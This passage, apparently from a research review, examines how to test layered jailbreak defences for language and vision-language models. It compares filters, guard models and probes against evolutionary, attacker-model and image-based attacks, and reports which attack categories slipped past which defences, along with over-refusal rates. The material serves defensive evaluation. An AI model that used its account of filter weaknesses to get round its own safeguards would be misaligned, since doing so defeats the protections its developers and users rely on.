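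When a combined attack fails, there may be no input that gets past every layer, or the search may have missed one. Testers can help distinguish these cases by running the same attack on the undefended model. If it rarely works there either, the parts of the attack have interfered with one another, and the low success rate against the full stack is weak evidence about the filters. Testers can then try a search that takes all the layers into account.

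### What the image tests should cover

Most of these methods come from work on text. Images add ways to carry a request, and each one tests different layers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMS*, measured how often an automated red-teaming agent could get harmful answers from vision-language models, and recorded success rates above 90% on Claude Sonnet 4 in three evaluations. Their classification of attacks overlaps with four categories that a test of a VLM stack should include:

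- Text in pictures puts some or all of the request into the image as words. It tests text recognition, the image filter and the model's own refusals.
- Split meaning combines a picture and a sentence that are each harmless alone, so it tests the layers that read both.
- Small pixel changes alter what the vision encoder or an image filter detects while leaving the picture much the same to a person. Chen and colleagues note that such attacks usually need white-box access or a very large number of queries, so they belong in the test only if the threat model allows one or the other.
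- Several turns spread the harmful purpose over a conversation. This tests whether each layer considers earlier messages and images or only the latest ones.

Automated attackers tend to repeat a few patterns that work, so a test could contain thousands of attempts but very few in one of the categories. Evaluators should set a minimum number of attempts for each category and report each category's results separately. Typing the same requests without a picture shows how much the image contributed.

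### Controls

An end-to-end success rate is hard to interpret without other measurements, the most important being the same attack's success rate on the undefended model. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the stack is not evidence that the filters work. A layer can block most of an attack's prompts and still add almost no protection if the model would have refused those prompts anyway.

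The searches against the defended and undefended models also need similar budgets. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, each search against a defended model started with prompts found by the search against the undefended one, so the defended models faced more searching in total. Some of them could therefore show a higher attack success rate than the undefended model even if the defence had done no harm.

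Testers should also attack each layer alone, and some pairs, to find out which layers contribute to the defence. Then they should remove layers from the full stack one at a time. One very strong layer can hide whether the others work, so the same researchers also attacked their seven-layer stack without its guard model.

The result of removing a layer applies only to the stack tested. Yang, for example, started with each trio from a set of four AI judges and added the missing one. When referrals to a human counted as catches, the added judge caught no additional dangerous actions for three of the trios and 21 for the other.

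Repeated runs show how much of a result is luck. Most automated searches make random choices, so two runs of the same attack can succeed on different requests. Each run needs its own random starting point. In an earlier version of the seven-layer experiment, some searches shared a starting point, which made separate layers look more alike than they were. Three runs are better than two because the third can show that a pattern in the first two was due to chance.

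Finally, testers need at least two unrelated attack methods. Two versions of the same method are likely to miss the same weaknesses, whereas in the seven-layer experiment the guard model stopped nearly everything from one method but let through about a fifth of the attempts from another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring the best attack on each input instead of choosing the best method overall. If s(a, x) is 1 when method a succeeds on request x, and otherwise 0, the two scores are

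best single method = maxₐ meanₓ s(a, x)

best method for each request = meanₓ maxₐ s(a, x)

Suppose a test has ten requests, and one method succeeds on requests one to four while another succeeds on requests four to six. The best single method scores 40%, but together they succeed on six requests, or 60%. The combined rate is closer to what an attacker with both methods could achieve, provided the stated budget includes the queries for both.

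The methods should include human testing. Nasr and colleagues found that, on a selected set of defences and tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part in their competition, which may explain some of the human testers' advantage.

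## Controlled experiments on assembled stacks

Only a few researchers have assembled several layers in a laboratory and attacked the result. In one of the most thorough tests, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak refusal training, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They deliberately chose a weak model because studying which layers fail together requires layers that sometimes fail. They then repeated the work on Llama-2-7B-chat, another 2023 model, which refuses far more readily.

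The experiments used two attack methods. One was an evolutionary search that evolved prompts over many generations and kept the ones that worked best. The other was an attacker model that used the target's replies to rewrite its prompts. Each method ran three times from separate random starting points, so the attack success rates in the table are out of 300 attempts on Vicuna.

| Layer | What it does | Evolutionary search | Attacker model |
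|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks unusual tokens, without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | Reads activations halfway through the network | 73% | 21% |
| Early probe | Reads activations near the start of the network | 75% | 21% |
| Guard model | Classifies the request and the answer | 3% | 19% |
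| Refusal prompt | Primes the model to refuse, through the system prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation vote | Has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |

An evaluator who ran only the evolutionary search would keep the guard model and perhaps the perturbation vote, and discard the other defences. The attacker model's results support the opposite choice. It got through the guard 19% of the time, and more attempts cannot explain its success, because it tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the evolutionary search. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard flagged the evolutionary search's recombined prompts as jailbreaks but classified many of the attacker model's rewritten requests as harmless.

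They add that 81% of the attacker model's attempts failed against the guard, only three percentage points more than the 78% that failed with no defence. The refusal prompt, which did nothing against the evolutionary search, was the best layer against the attacker model. The table is not a ranking of defences, because a longer search might overcome the prompt.

### Blocking attacks that would have failed anyway

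Developers often report a filter's block rate, the share of harmful prompts it stops. How much protection that provides depends on how many of those prompts would otherwise have worked. For a layer that only blocks, tested on a fixed set of prompts,

fall in attack success = P(blocked) × P(would have succeeded, given that it was blocked)

To measure the second factor, testers also have to run the blocked prompts through the undefended model. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with 800 prompts, the final 100 from each of eight evolutionary searches, with one search against each layer and one against the undefended model.

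On Llama-2, choosing between the middle probe and the token-anomaly check by block rate would have meant picking the wrong defence. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so its record of successes and failures had a correlation of 0.965 with the undefended model's. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295, but its correlation with the undefended model was 0.520, so it was stopping many prompts that would have worked.

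On Vicuna, the same probe blocked 30 of the 800 prompts. Attack success fell from 73.5% to 71.1%, so about 19 of those 30 would otherwise have succeeded. The probe blocked 89 of the 100 original harmful requests when they were entered without an attack, but Vicuna on its own gave harmful answers to only 7% of the 100.

### Shared blind spots or easy requests?

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether some pairs of layers share blind spots by attacking each layer separately and correlating the lists of requests on which the attack succeeded. Among the fifteen pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Taken alone, these correlations suggest that the layers share many blind spots.

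The control experiment repeated the procedure on the bare model, with no defence layers. Two independent runs of the evolutionary search produced lists that correlated at 0.62 on average. This overlap is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described for software, and it arises because some requests are easier than others. Only five of the fifteen pairs exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind the 0.62 average differed by 0.094.

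When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation dropped from 0.585 to 0.171. The layers' shared failures therefore can't be attributed to any particular pairing, and a developer couldn't use these correlations to choose layers, though the drop doesn't make the layers independent. The conclusion was the same for the attacker model, which had a lower baseline of 0.30.

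Two defences can correlate perfectly for a trivial reason. On Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.0 across the 800 shared prompts because neither blocked any of them.

### What the assembled stack let through

Researchers then attacked whole stacks and compared the results with a prediction from the separate tests. The predicted success rate was the share of requests on which the attacker had beaten every layer individually.

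| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly check and perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

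With the guard in place, too few attacks succeeded to test the prediction. In the other five stacks, the attacker did better than predicted. No pair of layers performed better than the stronger of the two did alone. All six layers together beat the best single layer by about 7 points, compared with the predicted 17, and the margins of error around the two results (57% and 65%) overlap.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put the gap down to interactions between layers. Luck in the separate searches probably explains much of it. Take two searches against no defence at all. Each succeeds on 74% of requests and their results correlate at 0.62, so the formula for two layers gives the share on which both succeed:

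0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

With this method, adding two layers that don't exist would lower the predicted attack success from 74% to 67%. The predicted reduction from the two probes was almost exactly the same, though they had no detectable effect against this attack. Each extra search adds another chance that the attacker will fail on a request through bad luck, and the method attributes those failures to the defences. The conclusion that separate tests overstate a stack's strength still holds, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the layers undermine each other's security.

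The evidence of interaction is much stronger for harmless requests, because there is no search in which luck could affect the result. The researchers used 100 harmless requests written to match the harmful ones. When the layers were tested separately, at least one layer refused 60 of these requests, so the seven-layer stack would be expected to refuse the same 60. It refused 83 in all three runs, including 23 that every layer had allowed on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the refusal prompt and the perturbation vote acting together. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from another benchmark.

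Removing the guard hardly reduced refusals of harmless requests. The other six layers still refused 82% of the matched harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Attackers who searched for an effective prompt got harmful help from that stack 57% of the time, compared with the 18% of harmless requests it answered.

None of the 300 attempts got through the full stack on Llama-2, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless requests. Llama-2 alone had refused half of the matched set. Without the guard, 6.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with a predicted 1.3%. With the refusal prompt alone, 5.3% of attempts succeeded.

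These figures come from tests of two text-only models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters, using single messages rather than conversations. Each attack also used one fixed method, whereas a real attacker could switch between several.

### Better results against fixed attacks

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, report much better results. They tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, and their most secure combination used two guard models on the input, a safety instruction in the prompt and three guard models on the output. It cut attack success by an average of 97.4% on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. On two newer models, it stopped every attack on GPT-5.4-mini and cut success by 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but refused about 8% of harmless requests that were worded to look harmful.

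Part of the difference must come from better layers, since this stack has five guard models and Alotaibi and Ahmed's had one. The attacks were also easier. Luo and Han picked the ones that worked best on undefended models, and although each attack could make several attempts at a request, nobody redesigned the attacks for the stack. Their 97.4% therefore describes protection against known attacks, and they acknowledge that their selection may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences.

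*A Layered Input-Output Defense* tested one stack against a fixed set of prompts and against an attacker with ten tries per request, and found it less effective in the second test. The stack adds safety instructions around the request and has the model check its own answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it reduced the share of requests that succeeded from 34% to 9.7% in the fixed-prompt test, a cut of about 70%. With ten tries, the share fell from 74.3% to 45%, a cut of about 40%. Most of the attacker's gain came from trying again, since an attacker who never saw the model's replies still beat the defence on 41 of a sample of 100 requests.

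Luo and Han's results also show that extra layers soon add little protection. Two input guards and two output guards cut attack success by 94.6% and added about half a second to each answer. The more secure stack improved that reduction by less than 3 points and added more than two seconds.

### Stopping attacks by stopping the work

A stack can also look secure because the system behind it has stopped working. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme case among AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or file storage. The study compared 66 set-ups: no defence, each of 13 defences alone, and 52 combinations of two to four. Each set-up faced 40 harmless tasks and 240 runs with prompt injections, and an attack counted as a success if the agent did exactly what the attacker wanted.

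With no defence, the agent completed 80% of the harmless tasks and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. One light two-layer stack marked where outside text began and ended and limited which tools the agent could use. It kept task completion at 77.5%, cut attack success to 0.4% and used 40% fewer tokens than no defence. A four-layer stack, which marked outside text, cleaned it twice and checked each proposed action, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 2 of the 40 tasks. In the attacked runs with this stack, the agent never sent a message, changed a file or did anything else with an outside effect, so it could hardly have carried out an attack.

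The four-layer stack had blocked every attack until the researchers wrote attacks for each complete stack. These succeeded 8% of the time against both the four-layer stack and the light pair. With no defence, the attacks written for the pair had succeeded 18% of the time and those written for the four-layer stack 14%, so the pair reduced attack success by a larger proportion. With 100 runs per stack, the difference is too small to show which is safer. But the four-layer stack had removed nearly all of the agent's usefulness, with no visible gain in security over the pair.

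The problem extended beyond one bad combination. Chen and colleagues identified the set-ups that no other set-up beat on task completion, attack success and token use together. Of the nine that included any defence, eight had only one or two layers.

### Order and handoffs

To find out why the four-layer stack failed, three of the researchers reviewed the records of its 38 uncompleted tasks. They traced only six failures to a single layer behaving as it did on its own. Thirty came from interactions, typically because one layer changed something that a later layer or tool needed. The causes of the other two were unclear.

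In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The marking layer added a marker to each word, which made the title long enough for the cleaning layer to inspect. The cleaning layer removed "Help" as a suspicious command, so the agent wrote only "me". When the researchers put the cleaning layer first, it skipped the short title and the agent copied the title correctly. In another task, the marking layer altered a file's identification number, and the tool reported that the file did not exist.

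Neither layer was faulty by itself, so testing each alone would not have revealed the problem. Small repairs to the information passed between layers helped considerably. Preserving the record of where cleaned text came from raised the four-layer stack's task completion from 5% to 35%, and all the fixed attacks still failed. Reordering does not always help. With a different pair of cleaners, both orders deleted information the task required.

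The order of defences also affects security. Luo and Han applied the same two prompt modifications in both orders. One order cut attack success by 21.9% and the other by 30.5%, but the order with the larger cut also did more damage to ordinary answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven layers in only one order and warn that a different order would make a different system.

Refusal training is also part of a sequence, because developers keep updating a model after training it to refuse. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models with pairs of defences in sequence. Each pair combined two different aims from safety, privacy and fairness. In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the later defence achieved its own aim but weakened the earlier one. For example, training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to forget private data undid 70% of the safety gain from earlier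 training to refuse harmful requests. The same sequence made a larger Gemma model safer. Each result comes from a single training run, so 57 of 144 is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens. The results are still a good reason to repeat an end-to-end test after any update to the model, even one meant to make it safer.

A layer can also fail because of an ordinary software bug. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) stacked four defences for an agent's long-term memory by wrapping each one around the next. One of them, a filter on retrieved memories, needed direct access to the memory store, which the wrapping blocked, so it failed on every question. Bhowmik noticed because the program raised an error, and fixed the fault before the reported runs.

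An earlier version of the same code had a fault that would have been worse because it was harder to notice. It counted a check that kept failing after several tries as a verdict of "harmless", so a broken defence would have looked like one that found nothing suspicious. Evaluators should therefore confirm that every layer returned a real verdict on every request. With the faults fixed, the four memory defences together increased token use by 4.5% and did not detectably reduce accuracy. But Bhowmik ran no attacks, and two of the four defences never blocked anything, so the experiment had little chance of detecting the interactions that Chen and colleagues found.

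### From laboratory stacks to commercial VLMs

In these experiments, the researchers could remove the guard model, switch off every defence, replay the same prompts and see which layer had acted. An outsider testing a commercial vision-language model can rarely do any of this. One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure exists, so the laboratory results justify checking a commercial stack for layers that break each other or that block only attacks that would have failed anyway. The results don't show how common such failures are in commercial products.

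The percentages don't generalise, partly because the same layers perform differently with different models. Chen and colleagues' four-layer stack completed 5% of harmless tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash but 50% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents acting as control-room operators, one set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. A plausible reason is that the guardrails look for structured output such as formal action requests, while the Claude model more often put harmful content in ordinary prose.

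No company could sell an assistant that refuses 83% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so a commercial developer has to set its filters more leniently or build much better ones. Developers can also train classifiers on their own traffic and ban accounts that keep probing for weaknesses, which none of these experiments simulated. A commercial stack could therefore be much stronger than Alotaibi and Ahmed's, but the laboratory results don't show by how much.

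Strong defences are also hard to study with these methods. Comparing layers requires some attacks to succeed and some harmless requests to get through, and several of Alotaibi and Ahmed's comparisons on Llama-2 failed because one of these conditions wasn't met. Luo and Han left out the most advanced commercial models partly because almost no attacks worked on them in trial runs. They also worried that providers might tighten the filters on an account that kept breaking the rules, which would change the system during the test. A developer can avoid both problems by testing its own stack with the strongest layer removed.

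The largest gap is that none of these stacks handled images. They had no image filter, text recognition or vision encoder, so the experiments did not measure attacks that arrive in an image or are split between an image and text. The findings on handoffs suggest examining text recognition, a similar handoff whose mistakes reach the text filters but not the model, which still sees the original image.

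## Experiments and benchmarks with images

Most researchers who work with images test requests with pictures on a model alone or a filter alone, rather than on a full stack of defences. The few who attack commercial products can't see which layers those products contain. What each result shows about a stack depends on whether the researchers tested a model, a filter or a product.

### Harm that exists only in the combination

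*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple, 2026) tested seventeen VLMs on 8,187 pairs, each combining a sentence with a real photograph or other existing image. Annotators judged the image alone, the sentence alone and the two together as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material, such as a history question about a violent event, touches on a harmful subject without promoting it and should get a helpful answer.

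Every pair therefore has three labels, for the picture, the sentence and the combination, in that order. That allows 27 patterns, but only 17 occurred. For example, the combination can't be safe if the sentence is unsafe by itself.

Pairs with the pattern safe–safe–unsafe are harmful only in combination. One such pair combines a picture of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. A model that gave each pair the worse of its two separate labels would get every unsafe–unsafe–unsafe pair right and every safe–safe–unsafe pair wrong, so a large gap in accuracy between the two patterns suggests that a model is doing something similar.

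In the results plotted by pattern for five of the models, accuracy was about 90% when the picture, the sentence and the combination were all unsafe, but 20% to 55% when only the combination was unsafe. The lowest scores were worse than random guessing among the three labels, which would be right a third of the time.

In 34% of the wrong verdicts on pairs, the model had judged both the picture and the sentence correctly on their own. In the rest, it had misjudged at least one of them, so failing to combine the parts is only one of the problems. The drop in accuracy is also much smaller across all 17 patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 72% of the pictures and 81% of the sentences correctly on their own, and 65% of the pairs.

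Palaskar and colleagues also present VLSU as harder than earlier benchmarks. With borderline pairs counted as safe, the best models reached an F1 of 0.746, compared with 0.91 for human annotators and at least 0.95 for the best model on each of three older sets. Part of the difference between the benchmarks comes from their mix of examples. The scores on the older sets imply that they held only unsafe examples, and a model that flags everything gets a perfect F1 on such a set. VLSU includes thousands of safe and borderline pairs, so flagging everything lowers a model's F1.

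A model that is bad at sorting pairs into classes, which is a filter's job, may still refuse when it should. The researchers therefore measured refusals separately, testing two models under two instructions, one that stressed avoiding harm and one that stressed being helpful.

| Model and instruction | Safe pairs refused | Borderline pairs refused | Unsafe pairs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, avoid harm | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
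| Gemini 1.5 Flash, be helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, avoid harm | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, be helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

With Gemini, the helpful instruction removed most of the unwanted refusals, but the model then failed to refuse nearly half of the unsafe pairs. Developers face the same trade-off when they write a system prompt. Qwen, however, did worse in every column under the helpful instruction. Two models are too few to predict how an instruction will affect a third, but the effects were large enough to justify measuring borderline refusals again whenever the system prompt changes.

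These experiments and benchmarks test models with at most an instruction as a second layer. None included a filter or an attacker trying to get past the defences.

### How much the picture adds to an attack

Early results suggested that an attacker's choice of picture hardly mattered. *JailBreakV* (2024) paired jailbreaks written for text-only models with various pictures. One type of text jailbreak succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open VLM, 62.9% of the time with a natural photograph, 64.7% with random noise and 62% with a blank image. The picture made little difference because the attack was entirely in the text.

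Other attacks put the harmful part in the image. They usually change several image features at once, which makes it hard to know what a defence should look for. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried to separate those features. They tested five VLMs with 313 harmful requests and four published attack families, keeping the instruction identical while changing the image. Before querying the models, they measured how detailed each image was and how closely it related to the request, and recorded whether its parts were photographs or generated images. They attributed a change in attack success to a property only when no other measured property had changed.

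Only one effect met that standard. Replacing pictures related to the request with pictures made for other requests lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by about 12 percentage points. Results for the other models either showed no detectable effect or could not be interpreted with confidence.

A difference of 12 points is small for this kind of experiment. On Gemma-3-4B, two versions of the same composite picture that differed only in padding and borders had success rates 19 points apart, and automated graders disagreed by roughly 10 points. Two of the researchers' own experiments on the number of parts in a picture were confounded because they also changed how visible the harmful content was. An evaluator who compares image attacks should therefore hold size, borders and layout constant, or the comparison may measure their effects instead.

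The attack pictures clearly contributed, since the plain harmful request rarely succeeded against most of the models, even with a harmless, unrelated picture next to it. The negative result is probably more useful to someone building a filter. Neither density of detail nor file size reliably separated the parts of one kind of attack picture from ordinary photographs of the same size, so a simple screen for unusually dense images would let attacks through or block ordinary photographs. The main experiments tested the models without a filter.

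Updates to a model can also change how well it resists attacks that use images. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half used only text, and the other half made equivalent requests with an image. The first round tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. The second used the same prompts to test their successors: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. People rated how harmful each answer was.

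The success rate of attacks with pictures rose from 9% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, while the rate for text-only attacks fell from 30% to 26%. A developer who repeated only the text tests would have concluded that the new model was slightly safer. The overall rate rose from 9% to 19% for Claude, but fell from 62% to 55% for Pixtral and from 39% to 34% for Qwen.

The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which probably explains part of the rise. The change from 17 raters in the first round to 12 in the second may explain another part. The prompts went through the developers' own interfaces, so the results reflect each model together with any filters its developer was running at the time.

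### Fifteen defences, one at a time

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, come closer to testing layers. Their toolkit contains 13 attacks and 15 defences, and they list 18 VLMs, ten of which appear in the main comparison. A grader gives each answer three scores:

- Harmfulness, H, runs from 1 to 10 and measures how serious the consequences could be.
- Alignment, A, runs from 1 to 5 and measures how fully the answer does what the request asked.
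- Detail, D, runs from 1 to 5 and measures how much a reader could do with the answer without looking anything else up.

An attack succeeds only if

H ≥ 3, A ≥ 3 and D ≥ 3

so a harmful but vague answer counts as a failure. This is sensible, but it makes weak models look safer than they are. MiniGPT-4, an older open model, had an average detail score below 3 for all five attacks that used its internal values. As Jia and colleagues point out, the model may have been holding back or may simply not have known the details. The score can't distinguish the two.

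In the main comparison, the most successful attack against each model worked on 15.3% of requests for GPT-5, 14.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 and Claude were most vulnerable to different attacks, so testing with just one of those attacks would have changed which of the two looked safer.

The researchers then tested 13 of the defences on GPT-4o. The table gives the success rates of four kinds of attack against each of five defences. The attacks were collages of many pictures, words written in a picture, words scrambled before being put in the picture, and requests split between picture and text.

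| Defence | Position | Collage | Words in picture | Scrambled words | Split request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| QGuard | Input | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| JailGuard | Input | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Input | 21.6% | 9.4% | 55.7% | 1.3% |
| MLLM-Protector | Output | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| ShieldLM | Output | 21.1% | 9.1% | 56.3% | 7.2% |

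QGuard stopped nearly all the scrambled words but few of the collages, and JailGuard did the reverse, so the two may work well together. If both only block requests, each of these fixed attacks would succeed against the pair no more often than against the better filter, which is 3.1% of the time for collages and 0.1% for scrambled words. The average over the four attacks would be at most 1.8%, compared with 5.6% for QGuard, the best single defence.

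Jia and colleagues did not test that pair of filters or any other pair. They also did not adapt the attacks to the defences, so the limit of 1.8% would not hold against an attacker who knew about both filters. The comparison does not include false refusal rates, so a filter that blocked every picture containing writing might do very well in this table even though it would make the product useless for tasks such as reading a menu.

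The other two defences, both tested on LLaVA-1.5, work inside the model. Safety training cut the success rate of split requests from 20.2% to 1.2%, and a method that adjusts the choice of each word cut it to 0.3%. The collage attack had a 0% success rate even without either defence, so its 0% rate with them is no evidence that they work.

### Filters without a model behind them

In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested only filters on user requests. They collected 183,977 requests from 37 existing sources, covering text, pictures, audio and video. About a fifth of the requests were harmless. Fifteen models labelled requests as safe or unsafe. Eight were dedicated filters, and seven were general models instructed to act as filters.

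The hardest requests in the benchmark for the models to detect were those that combined a safe picture and a safe sentence into something unsafe. The models detected 39% of these on average, compared with 63% of requests that paired an unsafe picture with a harmless sentence.

A filter can catch more unsafe requests simply by flagging nearly everything, so the researchers added two checks. In one, they paired harmless pictures with harmless questions worded like those in known jailbreaks. In the other, they replaced the pictures in unsafe requests with blank ones, so that nothing harmful remained.

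| Model used as a filter | Harmful combinations caught | False alarms on jailbreak-like wording | False alarms on blank pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 69% | 79% | 99% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 25% | 0% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Average of all models | 39% | 46% | 26% |

GuardReasoner caught harmful combinations most often, but it flagged harmless questions with suspicious wording at the same rate. OmniGuard rarely raised false alarms or caught harmful combinations. The two general models, Gemini and MiMo, separated harmful from harmless better than either dedicated filter.

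Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 99% of the requests with blank pictures, so its verdicts can't have depended much on what the pictures showed. The first column alone would make it look like one of the better filters. Any evaluator can test an image filter with blank pictures in an afternoon.

For an overall ranking, Wang and colleagues combine three scores out of 100, for catching unsafe requests (safety), passing harmless ones (utility) and avoiding the errors that the two extra checks look for (reliability):

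balanced score = (safety × utility × reliability)^(1/3)

Multiplying the scores keeps a high one from making up for a very low one. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored about 80, 35 and 12, which gives a balanced score of 32. A simple average would have given it 42.

The researchers also trained three general models as filters. Training raised Qwen3-Omni-30B's score for catching jailbreaks by 21 points but lowered its reliability by 12. The gain may be smaller on new attacks, because the training and test requests came from the same benchmark, although the two sets did not overlap.

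### Frontier models and replayed attacks

If a filter misses 61% of harmful combinations, the damage is limited as long as the model behind it handles them well. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the 167 pairs in SIUO, the collection that Wang and colleagues had used for harmful combinations. The models responded safely, either by refusing or by giving a harmless answer, 87% to 98% of the time.

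The two results are compatible, since a model may fail to detect a danger and still write something harmless. But the grader, Qwen3Guard, classifies only text, so it is unlikely to detect that an answer is harmful if the harm depends on what the picture shows. The rates of 87% to 98% could therefore be too high for the kind of harm that SIUO contains.

Ma and colleagues tested the same models on 4,852 harmful requests with pictures but no special disguise, including the SIUO pairs, and on 8,138 attacks from three published collections. The table shows the average share of safe responses.

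| Model | Harmful requests, no attack | Replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 75.4% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.0% | 68.3% |

GPT-5.2 responded safely more often to the attacks than to the undisguised requests. This suggests that the attacks were weak against it, not that they made it safer, since the two columns use different requests. In the text-only part of the same report, attacks lowered GPT-5.2's score to 54%, so it is hard to interpret the 97% as general robustness. One of the three collections was a sample of old text jailbreaks with pictures attached, taken from *JailBreakV*.

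The researchers left out attacks that query a model repeatedly, because generating the images is slow and the results are unstable. They still think it's reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to be safe against such attacks. Evidence from text suggests otherwise, since adaptive attacks beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, does not publish its attacks, to try to keep them from becoming outdated. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how strong the attacks are. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark tested five VLMs with 400 prompts that combine text and a picture, in five hazard categories. Images are still a small part of the work. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 test prompts and 477 test images across the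 whole family of benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) followed in October, with contributors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

The main result of version 0.5 is what MLCommons calls the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of acceptable answers without an attack − share of acceptable answers under attack

This builds in the comparison with unattacked requests that a bare success rate lacks. The same grader scores both halves, but its mistakes don't cancel out. It has a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If these are the shares of bad answers that it passes and of good answers that it fails, and if they are the same with and without an attack, then

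measured gap = (1 − 0.171 − 0.297) × true gap ≈ 0.53 × true gap

A system that loses 40 points under attack would appear to lose about 21.

### Combined defences and attackers who adapt

None of these benchmarks deliberately combines several defences and then attacks the combination. The tests of commercial models may have involved layered defences, but only because the developers had already put filters around the models. The published benchmarks also do not let an attacker adapt to a defence.

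In an image-jailbreak contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, participants could keep changing their approach until something worked. They submitted 41,233 attempts, and the company confirmed 14,448 as jailbreaks. That is 35% of submissions but only about 7 for every 100 turns of conversation, because participants experimented over nearly 200,000 turns. Neither figure is an attack success rate comparable with the benchmark results.

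*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 52.8% success rate against commercial VLMs with several defences. This overall figure doesn't show which layers failed.

### Input or output?

A developer who can add only one more filter could put it on the incoming images or the outgoing text. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that a small text classifier flagged most of the harmful answers obtained with one of their image attacks, but few of the refusals.

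An output filter should be a useful second layer after an image filter. An attacker can hide a request in a picture in many ways, and an image filter has to recognise all of them, including ones nobody has invented yet. But the attacker usually wants the answer in plain words, and an output filter checks those words in the same way however the request arrived. It also does not use text recognition or a vision encoder, so its mistakes should coincide less often with those of an image filter.

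The experiment supports this only weakly. The researchers ran the classifier on answers they had already collected, so the attack never had to get past it. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for answers it tends to miss, such as the coded language that Cunningham and colleagues described. Azulay and colleagues also did not report how an image filter would have done on the same attacks, so the two kinds of filter can't be compared.

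Jia and colleagues tested defences on both the input and the output, and the choice of defence mattered far more than its position. Averaged over the four attacks on GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 25.5% with no defence, 5.6% with the best input defence and 5.9% with the best output filter. With the weakest defence in each position, it was 24.8% for LlavaGuard on the input and 23.4% for ShieldLM on the output.

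Some harm also doesn't show in the answer. Palaskar and colleagues describe a model that responded to the rooftop picture and the remark about falling by saying that it's good to try new things. A text classifier given only the reply would classify it as friendly encouragement. Adding the typed remark would help a little, but the danger is in the picture. An output filter for a VLM therefore needs the image as well as the conversation to catch this kind of harm. Processing the image makes the filter slower and exposes it to some of the same image attacks as the model.

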